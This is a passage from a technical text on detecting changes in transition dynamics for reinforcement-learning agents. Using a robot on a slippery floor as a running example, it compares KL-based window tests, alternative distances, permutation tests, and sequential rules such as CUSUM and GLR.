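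Adjacent windows can miss slow drift. Suppose the passage gets wet gradually, with the probabilities moving evenly from old to new values over 4,000 steps. Two adjacent windows of 200 steps differ by a twentieth of the total change. For small changes the divergence is proportional to the square of the difference, so it is at most about 0.0004 nats, against a threshold of 0.03. The detector will almost certainly not flag a change at any point. With a fixed reference window instead, the divergence grows to 0.12 nats.

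With adjacent windows, the detector can also find an abrupt change for only a limited time. Once both windows have moved past the change point, they contain the same kind of data again, and the score returns to its chance level.

Sometimes the aim is to ignore slow drift. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) monitors the prediction loss of an agent that is still learning, so the loss changes even in a stable environment, and a fixed threshold would raise false alarms. The method instead compares the loss with a moving baseline that follows gradual changes, so only abrupt jumps trigger an alarm. The agent's learning is less of a concern for transition frequencies, because it does not change them as long as transitions are counted separately for each action.

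A fixed reference can also be long without delaying detection, since the agent collects it in advance. With 2,000 visits in the reference window and 50 in the test window, the 5% threshold is 0.061 nats, about half the threshold for two windows of 50 visits. The chance of detecting the leak rises from a little over half to about 85%. The main risk is an unrepresentative reference. Every later check uses the same data, so if the reference happens to contain too few slides, false alarms become more likely in all of them. A long window reduces this risk too, provided the environment didn't change while the agent was collecting it.

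A longer test window makes detection more reliable but slower. Fifty steps on the wet floor take about two crossings, during which the robot loses around 13 steps by not taking the detour. Two hundred steps take seven or eight crossings, during which it loses about 50 steps. However, the robot can detect the change before a long window fills with new data. When half of the 200 steps come from the wet floor, the divergence from the dry floor is already 0.033 nats, just above the threshold. With fewer new steps, the old data dilute them too much, so a long window may miss a floor that is wet for only a few minutes after each cleaning.

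An agent can run a short and a long test window side by side, but this produces more false alarms unless it raises both thresholds. Other rules accumulate evidence step by step, so the agent doesn't have to choose a window length.

### Outcomes that one window does not contain

If an outcome occurs in the test window but never in the reference window, the formula divides by zero and KL(new||old) is infinite. This happens easily with short windows. On the dry floor, about 8% of 50-step reference windows contain no slides, and a test window of the same length usually contains at least one. About 7% of checks would therefore give an infinite divergence even though the floor hasn't changed, which already exceeds the intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

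The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces zero with a small positive number, but the choice of number can determine the score. Suppose the robot records 42 advances, 8 stays and no slides in the reference window, and 40 advances, 8 stays and 2 slides in the test window, both ordinary results for a dry floor.

| Treatment of the missing slides | KL(new‖old) in nats |
|---|---|
| No smoothing | infinite |
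| Add 0.00000001 to each frequency | 0.57 |
| Add 0.000001 to each frequency | 0.38 |
| Add 0.001 to each frequency | 0.11 |
| Add half a visit to each count | 0.04 |

The 5% threshold at 50 visits is 0.12 nats, so whether the same data raise an alarm depends on the constant added to each count. A tiny constant barely changes the frequencies, but using one amounts to assuming that a slide on the dry floor is a one-in-a-million or one-in-a-hundred-million event, which fifty steps without a slide cannot support. Adding half a visit to each count is more cautious, and its effect fades as data accumulate. It can also hide a real change if there are many possible outcomes and few visits.

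*Harbormaster* (2026), a system for detecting anomalies in ship traffic, shows how much the constant can matter. It divides each input into at most ten bins with equal shares of the reference data and sets every share to at least 0.000001. If one of ten bins is empty in the current data, that bin alone adds 1.15 to the PSI, well above the 0.25 at which the system reports drift. The system also reports drift at a PSI of 0.10 if a separate test finds the difference statistically significant. Only this second rule takes the sample size into account.

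A likelihood-ratio test avoids the constant altogether. Instead of comparing the windows directly, it compares each one with the combined frequencies from both:

G = 2n × KL(old||combined) + 2m × KL(new||combined)

Here n and m are again the numbers of visits in the reference and test windows. Any outcome that occurs in either window has a positive combined frequency, so G is always finite. When nothing has changed, G has the same approximate chi-squared distribution as before. In the example above, G is 2.8, well below the threshold of 5.99, so there is no alarm. The chi-squared approximation still requires adequate counts, but the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary constant.

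### Testing many pairs at once

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for one state-action pair but not for hundreds. An agent with 100 states and three actions has 300 pairs. Testing each one at the 5% level produces an average of 15 false alarms per check when nothing has changed.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each pair then gets a rate of 0.05/300, or about one in 6,000. With three outcomes, the threshold for n × KL rises from 5.99 to 17.4. At 200 visits per window, the KL threshold is then 0.087 nats, and the detector still finds a leak affecting one pair about 70% of the time. At 50 visits, the threshold is 0.35 nats, and the detector almost always misses the leak.

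The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and is designed to limit the share of false alarms among all alarms, which suits an agent that will inspect or relearn each flagged pair. For each of K tests, the agent computes a p-value, the probability of a score at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/K. It then flags the pair at that rank and all pairs ranked before it.

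Ba simulated 20 monitored features, five of which had changed. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure found 91% of the changed features, compared with 61% for Bonferroni's correction. These figures call for some caution because the share of false alarms without any correction was 26% in the simulation, whereas testing 15 unchanged features at 5% should produce about 11%. The advantage over Bonferroni's correction does not depend on the simulation, since the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags everything that Bonferroni's correction flags and sometimes more.

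Adding up the pairs gives a single test. If each pair has n visits in both windows, the total of the n × KL values is approximately chi-squared, and its degrees of freedom are the sum of those for each pair. For 300 pairs with three outcomes each, the total averages 600 by chance, and the 5% threshold is 658. The weighted sum D is this total divided by the number of steps, T, so it averages 600/T by chance.

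The sum works well when many pairs change a little. If the robot counts each cell separately and the leak affects all 12, the change adds about 64 to the total at 50 visits per pair, which triggers an alarm a little more than half the time. But the sum can hide a change in a single pair. Even with 200 visits, one leaking cell adds only about 21, while the total typically varies by about 35 by chance. Testing the pairs separately detects such a change much better, and it also shows where the floor is wet.

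### A drift detector from a textbook

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) implements the method in a few lines of code. The function takes observations from training and deployment and divides the range of each feature into 30 equal bins. It adds 0.00000001 to the height of each bin, computes KL(training||deployment), and reports drift if the result exceeds 0.10.

The listing compares each observation feature separately, without the action or the next state, so it measures changes in visits rather than in transitions. In the slippery passage, each cell's share of the steps hardly changes after the leak. The divergence over the 12 cells is about 0.002 nats, so the function would report nothing, however much data it had.

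The 0.10 threshold is also the same for every sample size. With 30 well-filled bins and n independent readings in each sample, an unchanged feature scores 29/n on average, which is above 0.10 when n is less than 290. The intended 5% false-alarm rate would require about 430 readings per sample. With 10,000 readings, a threshold of about 0.004 would give that rate, so the function can miss changes that are clear in the data. Consecutive readings from an agent also tend to be similar, so the log contains fewer independent readings than total readings.

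Because the function puts the training data first, it responds weakly to new kinds of reading. If 9% of the deployment readings fall in bins that were empty during training and the rest are distributed as before, the score is −ln 0.91 = 0.094, and the function reports no drift. It can also report drift when only a few readings disappear from their bins. With 290 readings per sample and a feature that ranges from 0 to 1, two bins that each hold one training reading and no deployment readings are enough to raise the score above 0.10.

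The smoothing constant also makes the score depend on the feature's units, because the function adds it to the density in each bin, which is the share of readings divided by the bin's width. Suppose a delay ranges from zero to one second, and one bin holds 0.8% of the training readings but no deployment readings. If the other bins keep their relative shares, the score is 0.13 with the delay in seconds and 0.07 with the same data in milliseconds, so the function reports drift only when the delay is in seconds.

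Bista advises readers to treat the listings as minimal examples and templates, so it would be unfair to judge this one as finished software. To handle transitions, the function should count next states separately for each state and action, use the likelihood-ratio statistic G or add 0.5 to each count, and replace the 0.10 threshold with one that depends on the number of visits, outcomes and tests. Even with these changes, it needs states that recur often enough for their transitions to be counted.

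## Other distances for continuous states and images

Continuous measurements and camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a KL(new||old) computed from transition counts would be infinite even if the environment had not changed. The agent can estimate smooth probability densities instead of frequencies, but this becomes unreliable when the samples barely overlap or have many dimensions.

### Why KL estimates break down

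The KL divergence can be infinite even for a tiny change. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives the example of points spread evenly along a vertical line. If the line moves sideways by any distance, the old and new points never coincide, and the divergence jumps from zero to infinity. Something similar can happen in a deterministic simulator, where the state and action fix the next state exactly. All transitions then lie on a thin surface, and a small change in gravity can move nearly all of them off it.

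When the distributions overlap only slightly, the divergence is finite but hard to estimate. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) cites theoretical work showing that a common type of KL estimate is accurate only if the number of samples grows exponentially with the divergence. At that rate, a divergence 10 nats larger requires about 22,000 times as many samples. The divergence also adds up across independent readings. If each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings followed a normal distribution and shifted by one standard deviation, each would contribute 0.5 nats, for a total of 8.5.

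Comparing whole trajectories instead of single steps makes the problem worse because the probability ratios of successive steps multiply (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*). In the slippery passage, the squared ratio of new to old probabilities averages 1.32 for one step on the dry floor, 82 for 16 steps and about 940,000 for 50 steps. Very rare trajectories account for most of the 50-step average, and a short log will probably contain none of them.

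### Jensen-Shannon, Wasserstein and maximum mean discrepancy

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = (P_old + P_new)/2:

JS = ½ KL(P_old||M) + ½ KL(P_new||M)

With n visits in each window, the likelihood-ratio statistic G equals 4n × JS. Like G, JS is always finite, and it never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For the leak in the passage, M is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and JS is ½ × (0.029 + 0.024) = 0.027 nats. Some texts, including *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), leave out the factors of ½, which doubles every value. JS reaches its maximum whenever two distributions do not overlap, so it cannot show how far apart such distributions are.

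The Wasserstein distance does show this. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other:

W = min E‖x − y‖, over all ways of pairing old outcomes x with new outcomes y

After the leak, the probability of "advances" falls by 0.20. Of this, 0.10 moves one cell, to "stays", and 0.10 moves two cells, to "slides back", so W = 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.30 cells. The average advance also falls by 0.30 cells, because all the probability moves in the same direction.

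The Wasserstein distance depends on the units, so a reading in millimetres counts a thousand times as much as the same reading in metres. In the worst case, its sampling error shrinks only as n^(−1/d) for n samples in d dimensions, so halving the error in 17 dimensions would take about 131,000 times as many samples. Finding the best pairing is also slow for large samples. Arjovsky and colleagues instead trained a neural network f to maximize the difference between its average outputs on the two samples, while limiting how steeply f can change. They enforced this limit by clipping the network's weights, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to do it.

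Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two samples are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x,y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical samples and close to 0 for distant ones. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the definition:

MMD² = average k within the old sample + average k within the new sample − 2 × average k between them

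If nothing has changed, samples from different windows are on average as similar as samples from the same window, and the true MMD is zero. For the leak, with σ equal to one cell, MMD² is 0.8305 + 0.6968 − 2 × 0.7424 = 0.0425. The calculation requires no densities or trained network, but it does require a choice of bandwidth σ, which is often set to the median distance between samples. Kang and Seo (2026) used this rule for a related kernel method in *DOMIC* and found that half that bandwidth would have worked better for every type of change they tested.

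The table below compares the leak with a simpler case in which a robot always stops at exactly the same point until a change moves that point.

| Change | KL | JS | Wasserstein | MMD² (σ = 1 cell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak in the passage | 0.12 | 0.027 | 0.30 | 0.042 |
| Stopping point moves 0.1 cells | infinite | 0.69 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Stopping point moves 1 cell | infinite | 0.69 | 1 | 0.79 |
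| Stopping point moves 10 cells | infinite | 0.69 | 10 | 2.00 |

MMD distinguishes small shifts from moderate ones, but it also levels off once the shift is much larger than the bandwidth. In this example, MMD² levels off at 2.

### Density ratios from a classifier

An agent can estimate the ratio of two densities without estimating either density. It trains a classifier to output c(x), the probability that a sample x came from the test window rather than the reference window. If the windows are equally long, Bayes' rule gives the ideal output:

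c(x) = P_new(x) / [P_old(x) + P_new(x)], and therefore P_new(x)/P_old(x) = c(x)/[1 − c(x)]

The average of ln[c/(1 − c)] over the test window estimates KL(new||old). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is ln 2, plus half the average of ln c over the test window, plus half the average of ln(1 − c) over the reference window. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* applies the Jensen-Shannon score to sequences of rewards.

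In the passage, a slide has probability 0.05 before the leak and 0.15 after it, so the classifier's ideal output for a slide is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 and the ratio of the two probabilities is 3. The ratio is 1.67 for staying in place and 0.75 for advancing. The logarithm of the ratio averages 0.12 nats over the wet-floor outcomes, the same value as the transition counts give. The agent should compute these averages on samples it did not use for training, because a classifier that has memorised its training data can separate two windows even when nothing has changed.

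A classifier does not solve the overlap problem, because it can perfectly separate training samples that do not overlap, and training then pushes the estimated ratios towards zero and infinity. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* found that classifiers typically work well when the true KL divergence is below about 20 nats. However, *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows clearly wrong ratios at a true divergence of 9 nats, for two round clouds of points centred on (0, 0) and (3, 3).

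One remedy is to estimate the ratio of one density to the average of both, as in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025). This ratio cannot exceed 2. Another is to accept an inaccurate estimate if it is still useful. *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) found that classifiers estimated known KL divergences inaccurately but could still guide the training of a model on data with one or ten dimensions. A detector may also work with an inaccurate estimate, since it only needs a score that rises reliably after a change.

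A classifier that sees states, actions and next states also responds when the agent merely visits other places or chooses other actions. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, remove this effect with a second classifier that sees only the state and action. Subtracting its log-odds, ln[c/(1 − c)], from those of the first classifier leaves

ln[P_new(s'|s,a) / P_old(s'|s,a)].

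Suppose the robot uses "full throttle" for 10% of its steps in the reference window and 50% in the test window, both on a dry floor. For a slide after this action, both classifiers ideally give log-odds of ln 5, so their difference is zero. The average difference over the test window estimates D, the weighted sum of KL divergences that an agent with recurring states computes from counts.

Eysenbach and colleagues developed the method to adapt a policy from one environment to another, not to raise alarms. They argue that a classifier should handle many readings better than a dynamics model, and their results on a simulated robot with 111 readings support this. The method assumes that every transition in the new environment was also possible in the old one.

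### The permutation test

A detector still has to decide how large a distance is too large. For continuous data there is often no simple formula for this, but the agent can find out by shuffling the samples:

1. Compute the distance T between the reference window and the test window.
2. Pool the samples, shuffle them, and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between the two groups.
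4. Repeat the shuffle K times and count the distances that are at least as large as T.
5. Compute p = (1 + count)/(K + 1), and raise an alarm if p is at most 0.05.

The test requires the samples to be exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The real split is then statistically no different from a shuffled one, so its distance ranks among the largest 5% at most 5% of the time. Kang and Seo note that this guarantee is exact even for small samples. The added 1 counts the real split as one of the arrangements. Without it, the false-alarm rate can reach 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.9% with 100.

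Very small windows cannot trigger an alarm. If the reference readings are 50, 51 and 52 and the test readings are 40, 41 and 42, there are 20 ways to divide the six readings into two groups of three. The real split and the same split with the groups swapped both give the largest distance, so a test that goes through all 20 cannot give a p-value below 2/20 = 0.10. With four readings in each window, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

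The larger problem is that successive readings from an agent usually resemble each other. One window may fall in a fast stretch of driving and the next in a slow one. Shuffling spreads both stretches over both groups, which makes the groups more alike than two real consecutive windows would be, so ordinary variation looks like a change. When Kang and Seo simulated readings that each depended on the one before, a permutation test with a nominal rate of 5% gave false alarms in 24.5% of unchanged runs. Collecting more data may not help, because dependence can severely inflate the error rate even with unlimited data (*Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series*, 2024).

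Shuffling blocks of consecutive readings preserves most of the dependence between them. With blocks of 20 or 50 readings, Kang and Seo brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%. But the test then detected a moderate change in only 7% of runs, no more often than it raised false alarms. This is probably because the 600 readings in their example estimate an average only as precisely as 150 independent readings would.

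When states recur, the agent can avoid the problem by shuffling next states only within the same state-action pair, since these outcomes are exchangeable under the Markov property. With continuous states, it can shuffle whole episodes, provided the policy is fixed and the episodes are independent.

### Behavior-Aware Detection and Adaptation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, combined the Wasserstein distance with a permutation test in a method called Behavior-Aware Detection and Adaptation (BADA). It runs while the agent is training:

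1. In each epoch, meaning one round of data collection and policy updating, the agent records its states, actions and rewards.
2. A neural network converts these trajectories into behaviour embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise what the agent did.
3. The detector computes the Wasserstein distance between the embeddings from this epoch and those from the previous one.
4. A permutation test converts the distance into a p-value, using the formula without the added 1.
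5. If the p-value is low enough, the agent stores the previous epoch's embeddings as its old behaviour and starts to move away from them.

For the last step, the policy update maximises

expected reward − W(current, previous epoch) + δ × W(current, old behaviour).

The first distance keeps each update small. The second applies only after an alarm and pushes the policy away from what it did before the change. Its weight δ is the Wasserstein distance at the time of the alarm, so a larger change produces a stronger push.

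Liu and colleagues tested BADA in ViZDoom, a first-person shooter in which the agent sees only the screen. They measured detection with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of alarms that were correct and R is the share of changes the detector found.

| Scenario | What changed | BADA | KL permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Lighting and wall textures | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Health gathering | Texture of the medical kits | 0.90 | 0.50 |
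| Deadly corridor | Number of enemies | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Defend the line | Shape of the map and what to defend | 0.86 | 0.50 |

BADA did worse when changes were more frequent. In the basic scenario, its score fell from 0.89 with two changes to 0.78 with four and 0.56 with nine, while the KL test's score fell only from 0.52 to 0.49 and 0.43. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy may not have time to settle between changes. This points to a weakness in the method, since the permutation test checks for changes in the agent's behaviour, which also changes in a stable environment while the policy is still learning.

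The researchers also tested the adaptation step separately, by telling every method when the changes occurred. BADA recovered faster than an agent that restarted its training, and it outperformed a version that used KL divergence instead of the Wasserstein distance. But too large a δ reduced the average reward. The extra term rewards the policy for being different, whether or not it is better. If the passage became only slightly wetter and the average advance fell to 0.65 cells, a crossing would take 18.5 steps, and the robot should still prefer it to the 20-step detour.

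These results are weak evidence about how well KL divergence measures changed transitions. Liu and colleagues attribute the KL test's lower scores partly to non-overlapping distributions, but a lack of overlap after a change should make detection easier, because the real split would give an infinite or very large divergence and most shuffled splits would give a smaller one. KL fails when samples from an unchanged environment do not overlap either, as is likely with images.

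An MMD-based test in the same comparison also casts doubt on the explanation. MMD does not require overlap, but the test scored only 0.50 in the basic scenario, below the KL test's 0.70, and 0.56 in health gathering, just above the KL test's 0.50. The KL test may also have used different data. Liu and colleagues explain its results in terms of the distributions of environment states, whereas BADA compares embeddings of whole trajectories.

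Some of the changes BADA was tested on, such as new lighting and textures, alter what the agent sees but not how the game responds to its actions. The deadly corridor is the closest case to a pure change in dynamics, and BADA's lead was smallest there. That lead was 0.09, less than the standard deviation of BADA's scores, which was 0.16. BADA's results are therefore better evidence for comparing learned summaries of behaviour than for replacing KL in a transition test.

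### Edit operations on sequences of states

*Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* warns that BADA may need a lot of computation and data, and proposes a simpler comparison. It treats each episode as a string of visited states and measures how much editing would turn one string into another. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would do this. For example, if one robot visits cells 1-2-3-4 and another slips and visits 1-2-1-2-3-4, the distance is 2. The Damerau-Levenshtein distance also counts a swap of two neighbouring states as one edit. Dynamic time warping aligns sequences that run at different speeds. The study tested ten such measures, including versions that adjust for length.

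The first test used a 25-cell maze in which the agent moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8. The researchers compared 1,000 episodes with the best path, before and after adding random noise to the transition probabilities. They used a t-test to check whether each measure's average had changed. The table shows how many of the ten measures detected the change at the 5% level.

| Noise level | Same action every time in a state | Partly random actions |
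|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 0.2 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.4 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The length-adjusted Levenshtein measure, Jaro-Winkler similarity and a similarity score based on time warping detected all eight changes. None of the ten measures raised a false alarm when the researchers compared two sets of episodes from an unchanged maze. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers made only one such comparison for each type of policy. The t-test also assumes independent data, but each episode contributed several overlapping sequences.

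The scores did not rise steadily with noise. With fixed actions, the average Levenshtein distance was 2.65 without noise, 2.75 at level 0.1, 2.19 at level 0.2 and 3.05 at level 0.3. Random noise can make some moves more reliable, so a changed maze may bring the agent closer to the best path. The score therefore does not measure the size of the change.

The second test used CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, with seven small increases in gravity and seven in pole length. Two of the measures detected all 14 changes, and the plain Levenshtein distance detected eight. But the researchers trained a new policy for every setting. Two separately trained policies can behave differently even in the same environment, so the measures may have detected the new policy rather than the new physics. The results therefore do not show how well the measures would work for an agent that monitors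 a fixed policy.

### Choosing a distance

When states recur, transition counts with the G statistic are usually the best choice, because they keep each state and action separate and need no kernel, embedding or scale. The Wasserstein distance suits a few continuous readings in comparable units, especially when the size of the change matters. MMD is easier to compute when there are more readings. Both distances also respond to changes in the agent's route when they are applied to the states themselves. The agent can reduce this effect, though not remove it, by comparing the prediction errors of a dynamics model instead. If the agent has enough data to train the pair of classifiers, they can separate changes in the transitions from changes in which states it visits, without a dynamics model.

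Images need an embedding first, because distances between raw pixels may reflect the lighting more than anything the agent did. The detector can find only changes that the embedding captures. An embedding learned by predicting the next state from the current state and action is more likely to respond to changed dynamics than one that only summarises the image. Edit distances are worth trying when the policy is fixed, there are few states and the order of visits matters.

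## From a divergence score to an alarm

Whichever distance an agent uses, it needs a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms. Because the agent recomputes the score as new data arrive, often at every step, it needs a higher threshold than it would for a single test.

### Why a repeated 5% test always fails in the end

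A 5% test gives a false alarm in one of every 20 checks on average. Suppose the robot compares each new batch of 200 dry-floor visits with a long, accurate reference window. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% after 20 batches and over 99% after 100. False alarms are on average 4,000 visits apart, or 250 crossings.

False alarms accumulate more slowly when the tests use one growing record instead of separate batches, but they still accumulate. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports simulated school trials in which the treatment had no effect. The analyst ran a 5% test after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and 37.6% of the trials produced a false positive. This rate is lower than for separate batches because successive tests share most of their data, but it still rises with more tests. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), an analyst who stops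 at the first significant result can have a false-positive rate of 100% if the sample may grow without limit. Statisticians sometimes call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" (*Hypothesis testing with e-values*, 2024).

### Measuring false alarms and delay

A detector that runs forever will usually raise a false alarm eventually, so statisticians commonly measure the average time until the first one in an unchanged environment. They call this the average run length to false alarm, written γ here.

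A stricter alternative is to limit the probability of the detector ever raising a false alarm. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, build detectors of both kinds. With γ set to at least 10,000 observations, their less strict detector has at most a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000, but the chance keeps growing after that. The stricter version keeps the total chance below a fixed limit by requiring more evidence for later changes. This adds a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs. The stricter version may also never detect a real change, which makes the average delay infinite, so Saha and Ramdas instead give a bound on the delay that holds with high probability.

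The detection delay also depends on when the change happens and what the agent saw just before it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, point out that no detector with a given γ has the shortest average delay for every possible change point. Theorists therefore compare detectors by their worst-case delay. Gary Lorden's measure takes the worst change point and the least helpful data before it. Moshe Pollak's, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes, also takes the worst change point but averages over the earlier data that did not cause a false alarm.

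### The cumulative sum rule

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, starting from W₀ = 0:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + ln[P_new(s'|s,a) / P_old(s'|s,a)])

The agent raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. In the slippery passage, the possible increments are:

| Outcome | Increment | Probability, dry floor | Probability, wet floor |
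|---|---|---|---|
| Advances | ln(0.60/0.80) = −0.288 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Stays | ln(0.25/0.15) = 0.511 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Slides back | ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.099 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average increment | | −0.099 | +0.120 |

If the robot stays, advances, slides back and advances again, W starts at 0 and becomes 0.511, 0.223, 1.322 and then 1.034. The increment averages KL(new||old) on the wet floor and −KL(old||new) on the dry floor.

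The total tends to fall on the dry floor, and the rule stops it at zero. Otherwise, 1,000 dry visits would bring it down to about −99, and the robot would need more than 800 wet visits to get back to zero. Stopping at zero also spares the robot from having to estimate when the leak began, because W always equals the largest sum of increments over all possible starting points, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky show.

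A threshold of h = ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ visits between false alarms. This follows from treating the detector as a series of tests, one starting at each visit. Each test multiplies the ratios of new to old probabilities from its start onward. On a dry floor this product has an expected value of 1 at every step, so the chance that it ever reaches γ = 10,000 is at most 1 in 10,000. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that the first alarm from any of these tests then takes at least 10,000 visits on average.

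For γ = 10,000, the threshold is ln(10,000) = 9.21. After the leak, W rises by an average of 0.120 per visit, so the alarm comes after about 9.21/0.120 = 77 visits. That is nearly three crossings, over which the robot takes about 19 more steps than it would by the detour. If the robot has other jobs and spends only one step in 50 in the passage, the 77 visits take about 3,850 steps.

The guarantee understates the average time between false alarms, because tests that start at neighbouring visits tend to raise false alarms together and W usually overshoots the threshold. A standard approximation that allows for both effects puts the true average at roughly 157,000 visits. A threshold of about 6.5 would be enough for an average of 10,000 and would cut the detection delay to about 50 visits. An agent that can simulate the old environment can find such a threshold by trial and error.

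CUSUM needs both the old and the new transition probabilities in advance, and a wrong guess about the new ones can delay the alarm or prevent it. Suppose the floor becomes sticky instead of wet, and the robot advances with probability 0.55, stays with probability 0.45 and never slides back. This change is larger than the leak, with a KL(new||old) of 0.288 nats. A CUSUM designed for it would raise an alarm after about 32 visits. The CUSUM designed for the leak takes nearly 130, because it relies on backward slides, which never happen on the sticky floor. If the floor became so rough that "forward" always succeeded, W would stay at zero and there would never be an alarm.

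### Lorden's bound on detection delay

Lorden also proved that no detector can do much better than CUSUM. If a detector averages at least γ observations between false alarms, its worst-case average delay is at least

ln γ / KL(new||old)

in the limit of very large γ. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the bound to language models that start to make things up, gives the intuition. Each observation after the change supplies an average of KL(new||old) nats of evidence, and the detector needs ln γ nats before it can stop. In that study's own example, each word fragment supplies about 3.5 nats, so the bound is only 1.3 fragments for one false alarm per 100. The robot gets 0.120 nats per visit and has to wait much longer.

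CUSUM reaches Lorden's bound in the limit. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that George Moustakides proved a stronger result in 1986. If the observations are independent and the threshold gives exactly the required γ, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for every γ. Tze Leung Lai extended the lower bound to dependent data in 1998, under some extra conditions.

The bound applies to every detector that uses the same data, including one with a neural network or a Wasserstein distance. The KL divergence therefore limits how quickly any of them can detect a change.

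For moderate values of γ, the formula gives only a rough estimate of the delay. At γ = 10,000 it gives 77 visits, while the robot's well-tuned CUSUM needs about 50. The formula predicts the delay's growth more reliably. Each further tenfold increase in γ makes false alarms ten times rarer and adds about ln(10)/0.120 = 19 visits.

Detection is delayed more by a smaller change than by a requirement that false alarms be rarer. If the leak were half as bad, with probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), KL(new||old) would fall from 0.120 to 0.033 nats and the formula would give a delay of 276 visits. Halving the change more than triples the delay because the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change.

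With many states and actions, the relevant divergence is an average over the steps the agent actually takes, so it depends on the policy, as Banerjee, Liu and How (2016) stress in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*. A robot that spends one step in 50 in the passage averages only 0.120/50 = 0.0024 nats per step.

### The generalized likelihood ratio test

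An agent seldom knows the new probabilities beforehand. If it knows the old ones, it can replace P_new in the CUSUM formula with the frequencies it has observed since a supposed change. For a change after visit k, the evidence at visit n is then

(n − k) × KL(frequencies since k || old probabilities),

and the agent takes the largest value over all k. This is a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test. For a broad class of distributions with one unknown parameter, Lorden showed that such a test reaches the same limit as CUSUM, ln γ / KL(new||old), whatever the new parameter is. To keep the search manageable, Banerjee and colleagues consider only recent change points and ignore changes below a minimum size, which the designer has to choose.

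If the old probabilities are unknown too, the agent splits its record at every possible point and compares both parts with the whole:

max over k of [k × KL(first k || all n) + (n − k) × KL(last n − k || all n)]

For any one split, this is half of the statistic G, which compares two fixed windows. Searching over all splits makes a large value more likely to occur by chance, so the threshold has to be higher.

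*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) analysed this test for yes-or-no outcomes and applied it to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. The test's main advantage is that, unlike two competing methods, it does not require the designer to specify a smallest change. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) uses the test for transitions. For each state and action, it keeps a separate yes-or-no record for each possible next state, and it restarts learning when any record triggers an alarm.

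The choice of threshold makes an enormous difference. For a false-alarm probability of at most δ, Gerogiannis and colleagues use ln(n^1.5/δ) in their experiments. A proof in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (2025) uses the much higher threshold

6 ln(1 + ln n) + 2.5 ln(4n^1.5/δ) + 11.

With 1,000 visits and δ = 0.01, the first formula gives a threshold of 15 and the second gives 64. Suppose the robot records only whether it advanced and has made 1,000 visits on the dry floor before the leak. If outcomes occur at their expected rates, the first threshold triggers an alarm after about 175 wet visits and the second after about 3,000. The higher threshold has a proven guarantee, but the robot would lose about 750 steps before it switched to the detour.

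MASTER, another method for changing environments, has an even less practical guarantee. It raises an alarm when its performance falls below the theoretical bound for a stationary environment. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that in tabular problems it would need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector could respond.

The split test needs no probabilities in advance, but it does need enough data from before the change to estimate the old probabilities well. If the robot had made only 100 dry visits, the statistic would level off at about 9 no matter how long the robot then drove on the wet floor. The lower of the two thresholds is already 11.5 at 100 visits and keeps rising, so the robot would probably never detect the leak. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore assume in their theory that change points are far enough apart, although their experiments often violate this assumption.

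Saha and Ramdas's detector also requires neither set of probabilities. It accumulates evidence against every set of constant probabilities that could explain the whole record and raises an alarm only when the evidence against all of them is strong. They work out the method for a two-state chain, among other cases.

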